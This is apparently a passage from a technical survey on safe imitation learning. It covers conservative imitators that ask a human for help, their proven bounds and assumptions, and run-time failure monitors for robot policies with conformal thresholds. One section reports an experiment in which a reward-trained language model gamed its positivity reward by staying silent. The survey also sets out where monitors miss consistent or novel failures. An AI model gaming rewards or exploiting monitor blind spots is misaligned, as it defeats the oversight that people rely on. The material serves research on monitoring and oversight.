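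The cube arises because the imitator sees the demonstrator act only when it asks, which happens with probability $\theta$. If it saw every action, the squared disagreement among the top models would have a finite expected sum, because each disagreement would lower some model's weight. Since it sees only some actions, the proof bounds $\theta \times \theta^2$ instead.

The second result concerns whether the top set contains the truth:

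$$\Pr(\pi^d \text{ is in the top set at every step}) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w(\pi^d)}.$$

The proof tracks $1/w(\pi^d \mid h)$, which starts at $1/w(\pi^d)$ and, by Bayes' rule, never rises on average. A non-negative quantity with that property, starting at $x$, has a chance of at most $x/y$ of ever reaching $y$. The true model can leave the top set only if its weight falls to $\alpha$ or below, which means that $1/w(\pi^d \mid h)$ reaches $1/\alpha$. The chance that this ever happens is at most $\alpha / w(\pi^d)$.

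The third result is that unlikely events stay unlikely. Let $B$ be some bad event within the first $t$ steps, and let $p$ be its probability if the demonstrator acts throughout. The probability that $B$ happens under the imitator while the top set always contains the truth is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{27\,W(x)^3}, \qquad x = \frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,p^{1/3}},$$

where $W(x)$ is the number that satisfies $W e^W = x$. As $p$ approaches zero, so does the bound. It does so very slowly, because $W(x)$ grows roughly like the logarithm of $x$.

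This theorem doesn't require the designer to bound how bad an event can be. Earlier imitation guarantees, such as the $T^2\epsilon$ bound, limit the expected loss when the loss at each step is bounded. Cohen and colleagues argue that a demonstrator may have an arbitrarily good reason for giving an event zero probability, so a guarantee should cover rare events in particular.

### The toy experiment and the size of the bound

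The only experiment concerns a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The answer is yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the question. With three clients and four questions, there are 12 unknown probabilities and $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ candidate models, all with equal prior weight. A client leaves once the record of recommendations makes some other set of probabilities 100 times more likely than the one the client wanted.

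With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs with different random seeds. No client left in any run. In most steps, no client needed anything. The imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the requests that clients did make.

The imitator remained cautious for a long time. At step 1,000 of one run, models in the top set assigned probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44 to a particular set of four answers. The most probable model assigned 0.22, but the imitator used the lowest of these probabilities, 0.11.

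The theoretical limit on questions is far above this. With 17 actions (16 sets of answers and doing nothing), the bound on the sum of cubes is

$$s = 17 \times 10^{42} \times (24 \times 531{,}441 + 12) \approx 2 \times 10^{50}.$$

The theorem implies a limit of about $6 \times 10^{19}$ on the expected number of questions in a run of 32,768 steps. The limit would fall below one question per step only after about $2 \times 10^{50}$ steps, so the theorem does not explain the 487 questions.

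The huge number of models is only part of the cause. With two equally weighted models, two actions and $\alpha = 0.005$, which allows a 1% chance of losing the true model, $s$ is still about $10^9$, so the theorem would permit a question at every step for the first billion steps.

The bound on bad events is just as loose. It guarantees that an event has less than a 1% chance over the 32,768 steps of the toy problem only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing it is below about $10^{-10^{20}}$. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound here. Since $\theta$ is at most 1, no action is more than twice as likely as under the demonstrator, so no event over $t$ steps is more than $2^t$ times as likely. That still requires the demonstrator's chance to be below about $10^{-9{,}866}$.

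The guarantee about the top set, by contrast, is strong. The chance that the true model ever leaves the set is at most $10^{-14} \times 531{,}441$, or about 5 in a billion. If a client always wants a Michelin star, the same bound applies to the chance that the imitator ever recommends a restaurant without one. The theory therefore gives useful bounds on things the demonstrator would never do, but not on things the demonstrator does rarely or on how much help the imitator needs.

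The experiment only tests whether the method works when its assumptions hold, since the true model was on the list by construction. Sixty clients stayed, which is compatible with a loss rate of up to about 5% per client. The experiment also didn't include an imitator that never asks for comparison, so it isn't clear how many clients stayed because of the questions.

### Assumptions behind the guarantees

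The most demanding assumption is realizability, meaning that the true policy $\pi^d$ is on the list of candidate models. If it isn't, the models can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose a handwritten note says that a lift is broken, but no model on the list can process handwriting. Every model then assigns probability 1 to pressing the button, so the minimum across the models is also 1 and the imitator never asks the demonstrator.

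A longer list makes realizability more plausible. In principle, the list could contain every computer program that predicts actions, with a prior weight of about $2^{-b}$ for a program of $b$ bits. But a demonstrator whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits then has a weight of about $2^{-1000}$, and $\alpha$ must be smaller still. The limit $s$ grows roughly with the fourth power of $1/w(\pi^d)$, so it would exceed $2^{4000}$. Cohen and colleagues accept that realizability is infeasible in many settings, because a computational model will never match a person exactly. They think a close approximation would plausibly be enough, but don't prove it.

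The designer must also choose $\alpha$ well below $w(\pi^d)$ without knowing $\pi^d$. If $\alpha$ is too large, the true model may drop out of the top set, and the guarantees no longer apply. If it is too small, the imitator asks about implausible models for a long time. Cohen and colleagues give no general way to estimate $w(\pi^d)$. They suggest letting the demonstrator act for the first $N$ steps and using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which quickly raises the weight of the true model if most other models soon make wrong predictions. But if no snow falls during those $N$ steps, this doesn't separate models that differ only in their predictions for snow, which are the models that matter most to a monitor.

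The proofs also assume that the demonstrator answers within the same step. A travel agent can let an email wait, but a car travelling at 20 meters per second covers 100 meters if its driver takes five seconds to respond. The theory doesn't cover what the car does during those seconds or the cost of asking a person.

The bound on bad events also assumes what the paper calls fairness, which means that the environment and the demonstrator behave the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions. Pedestrians might violate this by waiting when they see a human driver but stepping back when the driver's seat is empty. A safety driver might also violate it by taking over less smoothly after an hour of watching a screen than someone who has been driving all along. The limit on questions and the guarantee about the top set don't depend on fairness.

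Finally, the set of actions has to be finite, and $s$ grows in proportion to its size. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has ten million actions at every step.

### Why an ordinary Bayesian imitator isn't enough

A standard Bayesian imitator averages its models' predictions instead of taking the minimum, and it doesn't ask. In the snow example, it would brake early half the time if its models had equal weights. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such an imitator can't rule out very unhuman behavior in new situations, however much data it has.

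Their argument applies to an imitator whose list contains every computable model, with more weight on shorter programs:

1. Pick any event that hasn't happened yet, such as the first snowfall.
2. For each model on the list, there is another that makes the same predictions until the event and then switches to some completely different behavior.
3. The switch adds a fixed number of bits, $\Delta$, to the program, so the second model has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the prior weight of the first.
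4. Both models predict every action before the event equally well, so data from before the event never change that ratio.
5. When the event happens, the imitator still has to give the strange behavior a probability of roughly $2^{-\Delta}$.

If $\Delta$ is 20, that probability is about one in a million. An imitator that simply samples from its predictions would rarely show such behavior. The danger arises when developers train it further to earn a reward. For chat models, they often limit the KL divergence between the further-trained model and the original imitator. A simple switch adds only about $\Delta$ bits to this divergence, and continuing after the switch adds almost nothing.

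The accompanying experiment used Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text, as the imitator. A second model started from Mixtral and learned to play a teacher in a written conversation. It received a higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation was limited to 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the reward program scored this silence as neutral.

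A limit of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behavior that the imitator produces once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you". They say the experiment supports parts of the argument but doesn't directly confirm the theory, because both Mixtral and the reward training are too weak for that. The experiment also shows what an optimizer can extract from an imitator, not how often the imitator misbehaves unprompted.

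Using the conservative imitator as the reference would close this gap in theory. It never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, as long as the true model is in the top set. A policy close to the imitator in KL divergence is therefore at least as close to the demonstrator, and such a policy can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. Sometimes no policy is close enough, and the system has to ask. But computing the imitator exactly is intractable for a realistic list of models, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it.

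### What an ensemble keeps of the proof

An ensemble of neural networks is the obvious way to approximate the set of plausible models. It can follow exactly the same rule for acting, taking each action with the lowest probability that any network gives it and asking with the remaining probability. Adding a network never lowers the probability of asking.

The central inequality needs less than full realizability. The imitator won't overestimate an action as long as at least one network gives that action a probability no higher than the true one, and this can be a different network for each action. For example, if the demonstrator passes left 60% of the time and right the other 40%, two networks might wrongly predict 50% and 70% for left. The imitator takes the lower prediction for each action, so it passes left unaided with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.3, both below the true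 values.

However, nothing guarantees that it does. The theorem about the top set assumes a list that included the truth from the start and weights that follow Bayes' rule. An ensemble has neither, so an error that all its members share also appears in the minimum. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the members cover every relevant group of plausible models.

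The limit on questions no longer holds either, because networks never agree perfectly and their small errors add to $\theta$. If five networks put the chance of passing left anywhere between 0.48 and 0.52, the imitator asks 4% of the time even on the open dry road. Asking only when $\theta$ exceeds a threshold would remove these questions, but the imitator would then sometimes act where its models disagree, and the inequality would no longer hold exactly.

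### Guarantees from other assumptions

Other theorists have replaced some of these assumptions. In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced "knows what it knows" learning, in which a learner may decline to predict when it isn't sure. More recent results concern agents that can do permanent damage.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) considers an agent that must earn reward while avoiding traps, states that permanently reduce what it can earn. If two possible worlds are identical except that the safe action and the one leading to a trap are swapped, no agent can tell which world it is in without trying one of the actions. Kosoy's agent can delegate any step to an advisor, who never enters a trap and in every state has at least a small chance $\epsilon$ of taking the best action.

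The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor, and discards those that become too improbable. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action. This is close to the conservative imitator's rule, since the agent acts only when the minimum probability that the remaining hypotheses assign to the advisor's taking the action is above zero. If the agent plans over a horizon of about $H$ steps, the number of delegations grows like $H^{1/4}$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for the conservative imitator's questions. But the proof requires finitely many states, actions and hypotheses.

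Kosoy's agent can also do better than its advisor, which makes it less suitable as an imitator. It takes only actions the advisor might take, but it can take them more or less often than the advisor does. If the advisor stops for a waiting pedestrian once in 200 encounters, the agent may stop every time.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that doesn't use Bayesian weights. At each step the agent either acts or asks a mentor, and its action has some chance of avoiding an irreparable catastrophe. They compare the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run with the mentor's.

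Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the others. For example, with a million steps, 1,000 questions and about 31,600 sections, the agent has to guess in nearly all of the sections and is wrong about half the time. If each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 8 in a million, the agent has about a 2% chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe.

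For the positive result, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes, so a form of realizability returns. Both results also assume local generalization, which means that using the mentor's action from a similar input is nearly as safe as using the right one:

$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

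Here $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ on input $x$ avoids catastrophe, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $L$ is a constant.

The algorithm occasionally asks the mentor at random and learns which policies in the class match the mentor's answers. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every recorded input on which the mentor took the proposed action. This improves on a plain nearest-neighbor novelty score by measuring distance only to examples of the same action, so a familiar input still triggers a question if the mentor has never taken the proposed action on a similar input.

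Local generalization is a strong assumption for raw images, as the note on the lift shows. Plaut and colleagues require only that it hold for some representation of the inputs, and they suggest that an existing novelty detector could supply the distances. The detector would have to place lift doors with a note far from lift doors without one, which feature collapse can prevent.

The algorithm's rate of asking and its risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's both approach zero as the run gets longer, but slowly when inputs have many dimensions. For inputs with $n$ dimensions, the upper bound on the number of questions in $T$ steps grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over a million steps this bound allows questions in 10% of steps for one dimension, 72% for ten, and 99% for 512, the number of features in Keller and colleagues' backbone head.

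*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward. It compares the agent with what the mentor would have achieved from the same starting point, so an agent that drives into a ditch gets no credit for behaving sensibly there. As before, the average shortfall and the rate of asking approach zero, but the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. The agent starts with no knowledge. An imitator with thousands of demonstrations should need to ask fewer questions, but the paper leaves the use of existing recordings to future work.

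## Warning signals inside a single imitator

Ensembles and conservative imitators compare several models, but many robots run only one policy because a second would cost too much to train. A monitor can still measure how spread out that policy's predictions are, whether its plans stay consistent over time, and how its internal activity differs between good and bad runs.

### Networks that predict their own uncertainty

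A variance-predicting network outputs a mean action $\mu(s)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(s)$. For each recorded action $a$, its training loss is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{(a-\mu(s))^2}{2\sigma^2(s)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(s).$$

Too small a variance makes the first term large, and too large a variance makes the second term large. The best value is the average squared distance between the demonstrators' actions and the mean, so the network learns how much people differ on similar inputs. This aleatoric uncertainty doesn't necessarily grow on novel inputs.

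Suppose the standard deviation of drivers' positions across a road is a tenth of the road's width, and the network learns this rule from recordings of roads 3 to 10 meters wide. If the car then turns onto a footpath 1 meter wide, the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 meters, so it is more confident there than on any recorded road. Training did not correct this because the recordings contain no footpaths.

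A mixture density network outputs several normal distributions and a weight for each. At the broken-down car, it can put half the weight at $-1$ and half at $+1$. If each distribution has a standard deviation of 0.2, the density is about 1 at $-1$ and $+1$ and 0.000007 straight ahead, so the crash no longer has the highest density. But the network learns its weights and variances from the same recordings, which don't constrain them in snow either.

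Evidential networks are meant to represent a lack of data directly by predicting a distribution over possible action probabilities. In the version that Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir proposed for classifiers in 2018, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ options. The probability of option $k$ is $(e_k+1)/S$, where $S = \sum_j (e_j+1)$, and the uncertainty is $K/S$. If the only options are left and right, with 50 units of evidence for each, both probabilities are 0.5 and the uncertainty is about 0.02. With no evidence for either, the probabilities are still 0.5 but the uncertainty is 1.

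This is the right distinction between the dry road and the snow, but training on the recordings doesn't guarantee that the evidence will disappear in snow. The loss also penalizes evidence for every option except the recorded one. When demonstrators split between left and right, this lowers the evidence for both, so uncertainty can rise on the dry road too. Designers can add artificial unfamiliar inputs to the training data, but that may help only with similar inputs.

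Some vision-language-action models generate actions as tokens and assign a probability to each possible token, which makes it easy to test whether a policy's confidence predicts failure. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju et al., 2025) tested four scores based on these probabilities. Their average AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.62 on simulated tasks not used to tune them. On a real robot it was between 0.46 and 0.54, about the same as guessing.

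### Consistency between successive action chunks

Action-chunk entropy measures the spread of actions sampled at one decision. STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency) compares samples from successive decisions. Agia and his colleagues published STAC in 2024 as part of a monitor called Sentinel, and his 2026 thesis gives a later account of it.

If a chunk covers $h$ steps and the robot carries out $k$ of them before predicting again, the old and new chunks both contain predictions for the next $h-k$ steps. STAC samples many chunks at each decision, measures the statistical distance $D$ between the old and new predictions for these shared steps, and adds up the distances from the start of the run:

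$$\eta_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} D(P_i, Q_i).$$

Here $\eta_n$ is the total after $n$ comparisons, and $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the old and new distributions of actions for the shared steps in comparison $i$.

In the broken-down car example, let the distance be the share of samples that would have to change sides. If the samples start evenly split and then all go left, this adds 0.5 to the total once. If they keep swinging between 90% left and 90% right, each decision adds 0.8, for a total of 8 after ten. Comparing single samples would be misleading, because two samples from an unchanged even split disagree half the time.

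The threshold is the 95th percentile of the final totals in successful runs, so STAC needs no examples of failure. Agia tested it on diffusion policies for several tasks, including closing a box with two simulated mobile robots and pushing a real chair. The chair task had 10 successful and 10 failed test runs.

| Score | Box: true-positive rate | Box: true-negative rate | Chair: true-positive rate | Chair: true-negative rate |
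|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| STAC | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o watching a video | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Sentinel (STAC and GPT-4o) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The box failures in the table were mostly erratic. In tests where the policies did the wrong thing without behaving erratically, STAC caught only 44% of failures. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model, which watches a video of the run and judges whether the task is progressing. This raised the share of failures caught to 93%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The model needs the video, since GPT-4o raised an alarm on every box-closing run when given only a single image. It is slow, taking 14 seconds on average to respond. On the chair task, the average detection time was 9.8 seconds for STAC and 12.9 seconds for GPT-4o.

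Gu and colleagues' tests show how much STAC's performance depends on the way a policy fails. With ten samples per decision, its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.85 for the policy $\pi_0$-FAST but 0.48 for $\pi_0$. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) offer a likely explanation in *FailureSpot*. They observed that $\pi_0$-FAST often fails by swinging its arm about, while $\pi_0$ tends to repeat the same failed grasp. Repeating a grasp would keep the robot's plans very consistent, and STAC detects failures by looking for inconsistent plans.

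### The diffusion training loss

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, reuse a diffusion policy's training loss as a run-time score. After the policy generates an action sequence $a$ for observation $o$, the monitor adds fresh noise to it and checks how well the policy's network can recover that noise. For a network that predicts noise, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - f_\theta\big(o,\ \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,a + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\ t\big)\big\rVert^2,$$

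where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $t$ is the noise level, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the action remains. The monitor averages over 512 random combinations. In most tasks, it calls the demonstrator when the loss exceeds the 99th percentile of the losses on the training data, once or twice in a row.

The score should stay low where some demonstrators turn left and others turn right, unlike the variance of actions sampled from an ensemble, because the network was trained to remove noise from both turns.

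Lee and colleagues tested the score on 100 simulated runs per task. It caught 88% of failures in stacking cubes and 68% in plugging in a charger. Its true-negative rates, the shares of successful runs it did not flag, were 77% and 82%. They also trained policies to push a T-shaped block, using demonstrations from either one demonstrator or two who turned the block in opposite directions. With one demonstrator, the score caught 83% of failures and had a true-negative rate of 92%. With two, it caught every failure, but its true-negative rate fell to 52%. An ensemble of five policies caught 29% of failures in the two-demonstrator task, with a true-negative rate of 90%.

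Part of that change probably comes from the threshold, which was the 90th percentile for the two-demonstrator task. The demonstrators in these simulations were planning programs and trained agents, whose behavior may vary less than people's. The comparison with the ensemble on the charger task is unreliable because the reported accuracy of 0.37 is impossible. Accuracy must lie between the true-positive and true-negative rates, which were reported as 0.22 and 0.27.

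In one charger run, the score triggered a call for help at 9.1 seconds, when the plug began to slip. The ensemble raised no alarm before the run timed out at 25 seconds. Agia found that a similar score did almost as well as STAC on the box-closing task but worse on the task of pushing a T-shaped block, where successful actions vary more, so it isn't clear that the loss handles varied demonstrations well in general.

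The loss can also miss confident errors completely. Suppose that, on some novel input, the network removes noise as if the only possible action were $a^*$. Its prediction for a noisy action $x$ is then $(x-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,a^*)/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. The policy generates $a^*$, and the monitor adds noise to get $x = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,a^* + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. Substituting this into the prediction gives $\epsilon$, so the loss is zero whether or not $a^*$ is a good action. The loss measures only whether the policy's predictions are consistent with the action it generated, so it can be zero even when a robot is pressing the button of a broken lift.

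### Predicting the distance from a demonstrator's action

A separate predictor can use information that the policy's own output doesn't contain. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) trains one to estimate how far a sampled action is from the demonstrator's, given the action and the internal features from which the policy generated it. The training label is the distance to the action recorded for the same observation, so nobody has to label failures. The predictor estimates a high percentile of this distance. At run time the policy samples several candidate actions, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest estimate.

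This comes close to measuring action deviation on familiar inputs, but it can fail badly when demonstrators differ. At the broken-down car, the candidates "left" and "right" are each at distance 0 from half of the recorded actions and 2 from the other half, so each has a 90th percentile distance of 2. Driving straight ahead is always at distance 1, so with an accurate predictor the method would select the crash if the policy ever proposed it. Lyu and colleagues explicitly assume that the recorded action is a meaningful reference for valid behavior. They monitor unfamiliar situations separately, using the Mahalanobis distance of the policy's internal state.

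### Learning from successful and failed runs

Engineers who have recorded failures can train a monitor to predict them. Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023), in *Asking for Help*, did this for a robot that opens latched doors in office buildings. They used about 2,900 human demonstrations, all successful, and about 9,000 runs of more than 100 earlier policies. A person had labeled each run a success or a failure.

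Their network has one output for the action and another for the value of the current state, both computed from the same depth-camera features. The training target for the value is

$$G(s) = \gamma^{\Delta} r,$$

where $r$ is $1$ for a success and $-1$ for a failure, $\Delta$ is the distance to the end of the run, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\Delta$ counts frames, the target is $-0.36$ twenty frames before a failure and $-0.006$ a hundred frames before it. The normal opening of a failed run therefore counts as roughly neutral. The best version measured $\Delta$ by how much the image changed instead of by time, perhaps because a robot standing still sees nearly identical frames that shouldn't have different values.

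The robot asks for help when the value stays at or below $-0.15$ for two seconds. On more than 2,000 held-out runs, this caught 81% of failures, and 86% of alarms were correct. A classifier that gave every frame of a run the same label caught 74%, with 73% of alarms correct. Cutting the delay to half a second made the value-based alarm only slightly less accurate, but catching 97% of failures produced 57% false positives.

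Gokmen and colleagues also report false alarms on 14% of successful runs, but that figure appears to be the share of alarms that were false. Their overall accuracy of 0.89 implies that the monitor raised false alarms on about 7% of successful runs and that about a third of the test runs failed. With the same detection and false-alarm rates on a policy that fails 15% of the time, only about two in three alarms would be correct. The study tested the monitor on only one task.

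### Reading failure from a general policy's features

Collecting thousands of runs for every task is impractical for a policy meant to follow many instructions. SAFE, Gu and colleagues' monitor, trains a small network, often called a probe, on the last-layer features of a vision-language-action model, using runs from several tasks. One version gives each step a number between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total as its score. Each run is labeled only as a success or a failure, so training raises the score at every step of a failed run and lowers it at every step of a successful one.

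This design could exploit a flaw in the LIBERO simulator, which stops a run as soon as it succeeds but lets failures continue to the time limit. A detector that only counted steps would separate successes from failures perfectly. Gu and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing all runs of a task at the length of its shortest run.

Across four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark, the average AUROC was 0.81 on the tasks used for training and 0.78 on other tasks. On a real robot, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, the average was 0.87 on training tasks and 0.64 on other tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

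The probe adds less than a millisecond per decision, and its alarms often came before a person watching the video would have intervened. For $\pi_0$-FAST in simulation, it flagged 40% of the failures right after the first time step, which Gu and colleagues call forecasting. Nothing has gone wrong by then, so the probe may partly be recognizing difficult tasks or starting positions. That would be useful for deciding whether to begin a run but wouldn't show when the run goes wrong.

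Ma and colleagues argue that one label per run teaches a probe to treat the normal start of a failed run as failure. Their method, FailureSpot, labels individual time steps instead. To save effort, they first train the probe on labels computed automatically from the policy's actions. These labels are higher when successive action chunks conflict or movements are large. People then mark where failure begins, and any recovery, in at most about two dozen runs on which the probe is least certain.

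The tests used ten simulated tasks, three for training and seven for testing. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones on tasks outside the training set. The first column of results comes from Gu and colleagues, who trained on seven of the same ten tasks. The other two columns come from Ma and colleagues.

| Policy | SAFE, seven training tasks | SAFE, three training tasks | FailureSpot, three training tasks |
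|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| OpenVLA | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

For $\pi_0$, FailureSpot also classified individual time steps much better than SAFE, with an AUROC of 0.91 versus 0.77. At FailureSpot's most accurate threshold, the alarm came before the average time at which a person had marked the start of failure, though many individual alarms could still have been late.

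For OpenVLA, FailureSpot was no better than chance at telling failed runs from successful ones. Ma and colleagues point out that OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, so there are no overlapping chunks to compare. The automatic labels may be another cause. OpenVLA often fails by freezing, and if larger movements raise the label, a frozen arm will look normal. For $\pi_0$, a probe trained only on the automatic labels had an AUROC of 0.30, so it tended to score successful runs as worse than failed ones. Human labels reversed this tendency.

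### Known failures and new ones

SAFE did worse with three training tasks than with seven for all three policies. The smaller set also contained fewer runs, and the two studies may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that a probe needs examples from many tasks to learn signs of failure that carry over to other tasks.

Even the results on held-out tasks are little evidence that a probe can detect new kinds of failure. A robot can miss its grasp on a cup in much the same way as it missed a bowl, so a new task may contain only familiar failures. A harder test would be to train the probe on missed grasps and dropped objects and then test it on collisions, but none of these three studies reports one. The labels don't determine what a probe should output for a collision unlike anything in its training runs, just as recordings from roads didn't determine the predicted variance on a footpath.

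STAC and the diffusion loss don't need failure labels, so they aren't limited to known failures, but they miss errors that the policy makes consistently. A probe trained to recognize repeated missed grasps can catch some of those errors. Running both kinds of detector would probably catch more failures but also raise more false alarms. In Agia's box-closing test, adding GPT-4o to STAC raised the false-alarm rate from 6% to 13%.

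## Conformal calibration and what its guarantees cover

Every score described so far needs a threshold to raise an alarm. FIPER, FAIL-Detect, STAC and SAFE all use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns recorded scores into a threshold with a proven limit on its error rate. The technique needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). But it often limits a different error rate from the one that matters most for safety, and the limit may no longer apply once the robot's surroundings change.

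### A threshold from successful runs

Split conformal prediction keeps some data out of training and uses it only to set the threshold. For a robot's monitor, this calibration set usually consists of $n$ successful rollouts. The designer chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, $\alpha$, and takes three steps:

1. Record the highest score in each calibration run.
2. Compute $k = (n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up to a whole number.
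3. Use the $k$th smallest recorded score as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a new run's score exceeds it.

With 50 successful runs and a 10% target, $51 \times 0.9 = 45.9$, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score.

The guarantee holds if a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ runs is equally probable. This is reasonable if the same robot works in the same room and someone places the objects at random in the same way each time. The proof is short:

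1. Rank the new run's highest score among all $n+1$ scores, breaking ties at random. By exchangeability, every rank from 1 to $n+1$ is equally likely.
2. The new run raises an alarm only if its score is above the $k$th smallest calibration score, so its rank must be at least $k+1$.
3. There are $n+1-k$ such ranks, so the probability of an alarm is at most $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$.
4. Since $k$ is at least $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, this probability is at most $\alpha$.

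In the example it is 5/51, or 9.8%.

Fifty runs are too few for a 1% target. The formula gives $k = 51$, but there is no 51st score, so the proof holds only for an infinite threshold, at which the monitor never raises an alarm. A 1% target needs at least 99 runs, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the highest score among them. In general, a target of $\alpha$ needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ runs.

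The proof also assumes that the designer fixed the score before looking at the calibration runs. If a novelty detector trains on those same runs, it will probably score them lower than new runs, and the actual false-alarm rate will be above the target.

### From single checks to whole rollouts

A robot may check its score hundreds of times in one run. If each of 100 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of successful runs would raise at least one. Calibrating on each run's highest score avoids this. A run raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the 10% limit applies to the whole run. Scores within a run can depend on one another in any way, since only whole runs have to be exchangeable.

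A constant threshold can be insensitive, however. Suppose the score is normally about 0.2 but rises to 0.6 whenever the gripper closes. The threshold has to be above 0.6 for the entire run, so a score of 0.5 while the arm crosses empty space raises no alarm. Functional conformal prediction, which Xu and colleagues use in FAIL-Detect, replaces the constant with a band that changes over time. One part of the calibration set supplies the average score $\mu_t$ and a measure of spread $s_t$ at each time step $t$. For each run in the other part, the designer computes the largest deviation above the average,

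$$D = \max_t \frac{x_t - \mu_t}{s_t},$$

where $x_t$ is the run's score at time $t$. If $h$ is the threshold that split conformal prediction gives for these deviations, the alarm threshold at time $t$ is $\mu_t + h s_t$. Each run contributes a single number $D$, so the same proof applies.

Splitting the calibration set leaves fewer runs for choosing $h$. FAIL-Detect's 5% target requires at least 19 runs in the second part, but Xu and colleagues had only 17 to 30 successful runs in total for altered conditions. If they divided these evenly, the second part had at most 15 runs, and even setting $h$ to the largest deviation among them could only bound the false-alarm rate at 1 in 16, or about 6%.

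### Four claims about error rates

A monitor's "90% guarantee" could mean several things. The table shows what calibration on successful runs provides for a kitchen robot.

| Claim | Meaning | Provided? |
|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | At most 10% of successful runs in familiar conditions raise an alarm | yes |
| Few misses | At most 10% of failed runs raise no alarm | no |
| Average guarantee | The false-alarm limit holds on average over runs and calibration sets | yes |
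| Guarantee for one input | The false-alarm limit holds for the particular scene in front of the robot | no |

A limit on the average false-alarm rate still allows large differences between settings. If nine in ten successful runs take place in one kitchen and the rest in another, a monitor could stop every successful run in the second kitchen and none in the first and still meet a 10% limit. Calibrating separately for each kitchen would solve this, but a designer can't calibrate separately for each camera image, because the calibration set contains no other runs with exactly the same input. Without further assumptions, no useful threshold can guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays within the limit for every image.

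The proven false-alarm rate is also an average over calibration sets, although a designer normally has only one. With 50 runs and the 46th smallest score as the threshold, about 43% of possible calibration sets give an actual false-alarm rate above 10%, and about 5% give one above 17%. A designer who needs confidence in their own calibration set has to aim for a lower average rate or collect more runs.

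### Why misses are harder to limit

Suppose a monitor ignores its input and assigns each run a random number as its score. If the designer calibrates it on 50 successes, at most 10% of new successes will raise an alarm, as the proof guarantees. But only about 10% of failures will raise one, so the monitor will miss about 90% of them. The proof doesn't rule this out because it doesn't cover the scores of failed runs.

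A designer who has recorded failures can apply the same procedure to them. With 20 failures and a 10% limit on misses, the designer takes the highest score from each failure and sets the threshold at the second-lowest of these 20 values. A new failure that is exchangeable with the recorded ones then has at most a 2 in 21 chance of being missed because its highest score is below the threshold.

Exchangeability is much harder to defend for failures than for successes. If the recorded failures are all missed grasps and dropped objects, a collision is not exchangeable with them, and its score could be anything. Suppose calibration limits the miss rate to 10% for the recorded kinds of failure, but one future failure in five is of a new kind. If the detector misses every failure of a new kind, the overall miss rate could be as high as $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28$. The 10% limit is not very reassuring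 if the new kinds are also the most dangerous.

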